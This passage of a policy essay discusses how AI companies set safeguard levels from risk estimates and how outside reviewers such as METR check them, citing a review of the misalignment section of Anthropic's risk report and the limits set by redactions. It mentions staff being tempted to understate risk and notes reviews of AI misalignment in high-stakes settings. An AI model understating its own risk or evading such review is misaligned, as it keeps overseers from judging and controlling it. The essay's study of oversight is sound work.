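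A hybrid rule could also let a risk estimate raise the required safeguards but not lower them. Suppose models past the threshold must have safeguards that remove 80% of the risk. If an estimate shows that a model needs 90%, the company provides 90%, but if it shows that 30% would be enough, the company still provides 80%. Some models would then get more protection than they need, but staff would gain nothing by pushing an estimate below the level that justifies the 80% default. They might still be tempted to understate risk above that level, so the rule would reduce the need for outside checks but not remove it.

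### Who could check the numbers

Outside checks have so far depended heavily on what Anthropic was willing to allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of METR's two reviews of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

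For the other review, on automated research, METR also had extensive data that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Readers of a probability estimate would need at least this disclosure, because one redacted assumption can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

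Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and its redactions would stop outsiders from judging the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they receive an almost complete version of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it didn't. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, which gives the company some internal critics.

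With this kind of access, a reviewer could replace the company's figure for attackers with one from a government, ask other experts about the effect of the safeguards, and check whether the model still met the limit. But the reviewer would need to know the limit, and none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had stated an acceptable probability of harm.
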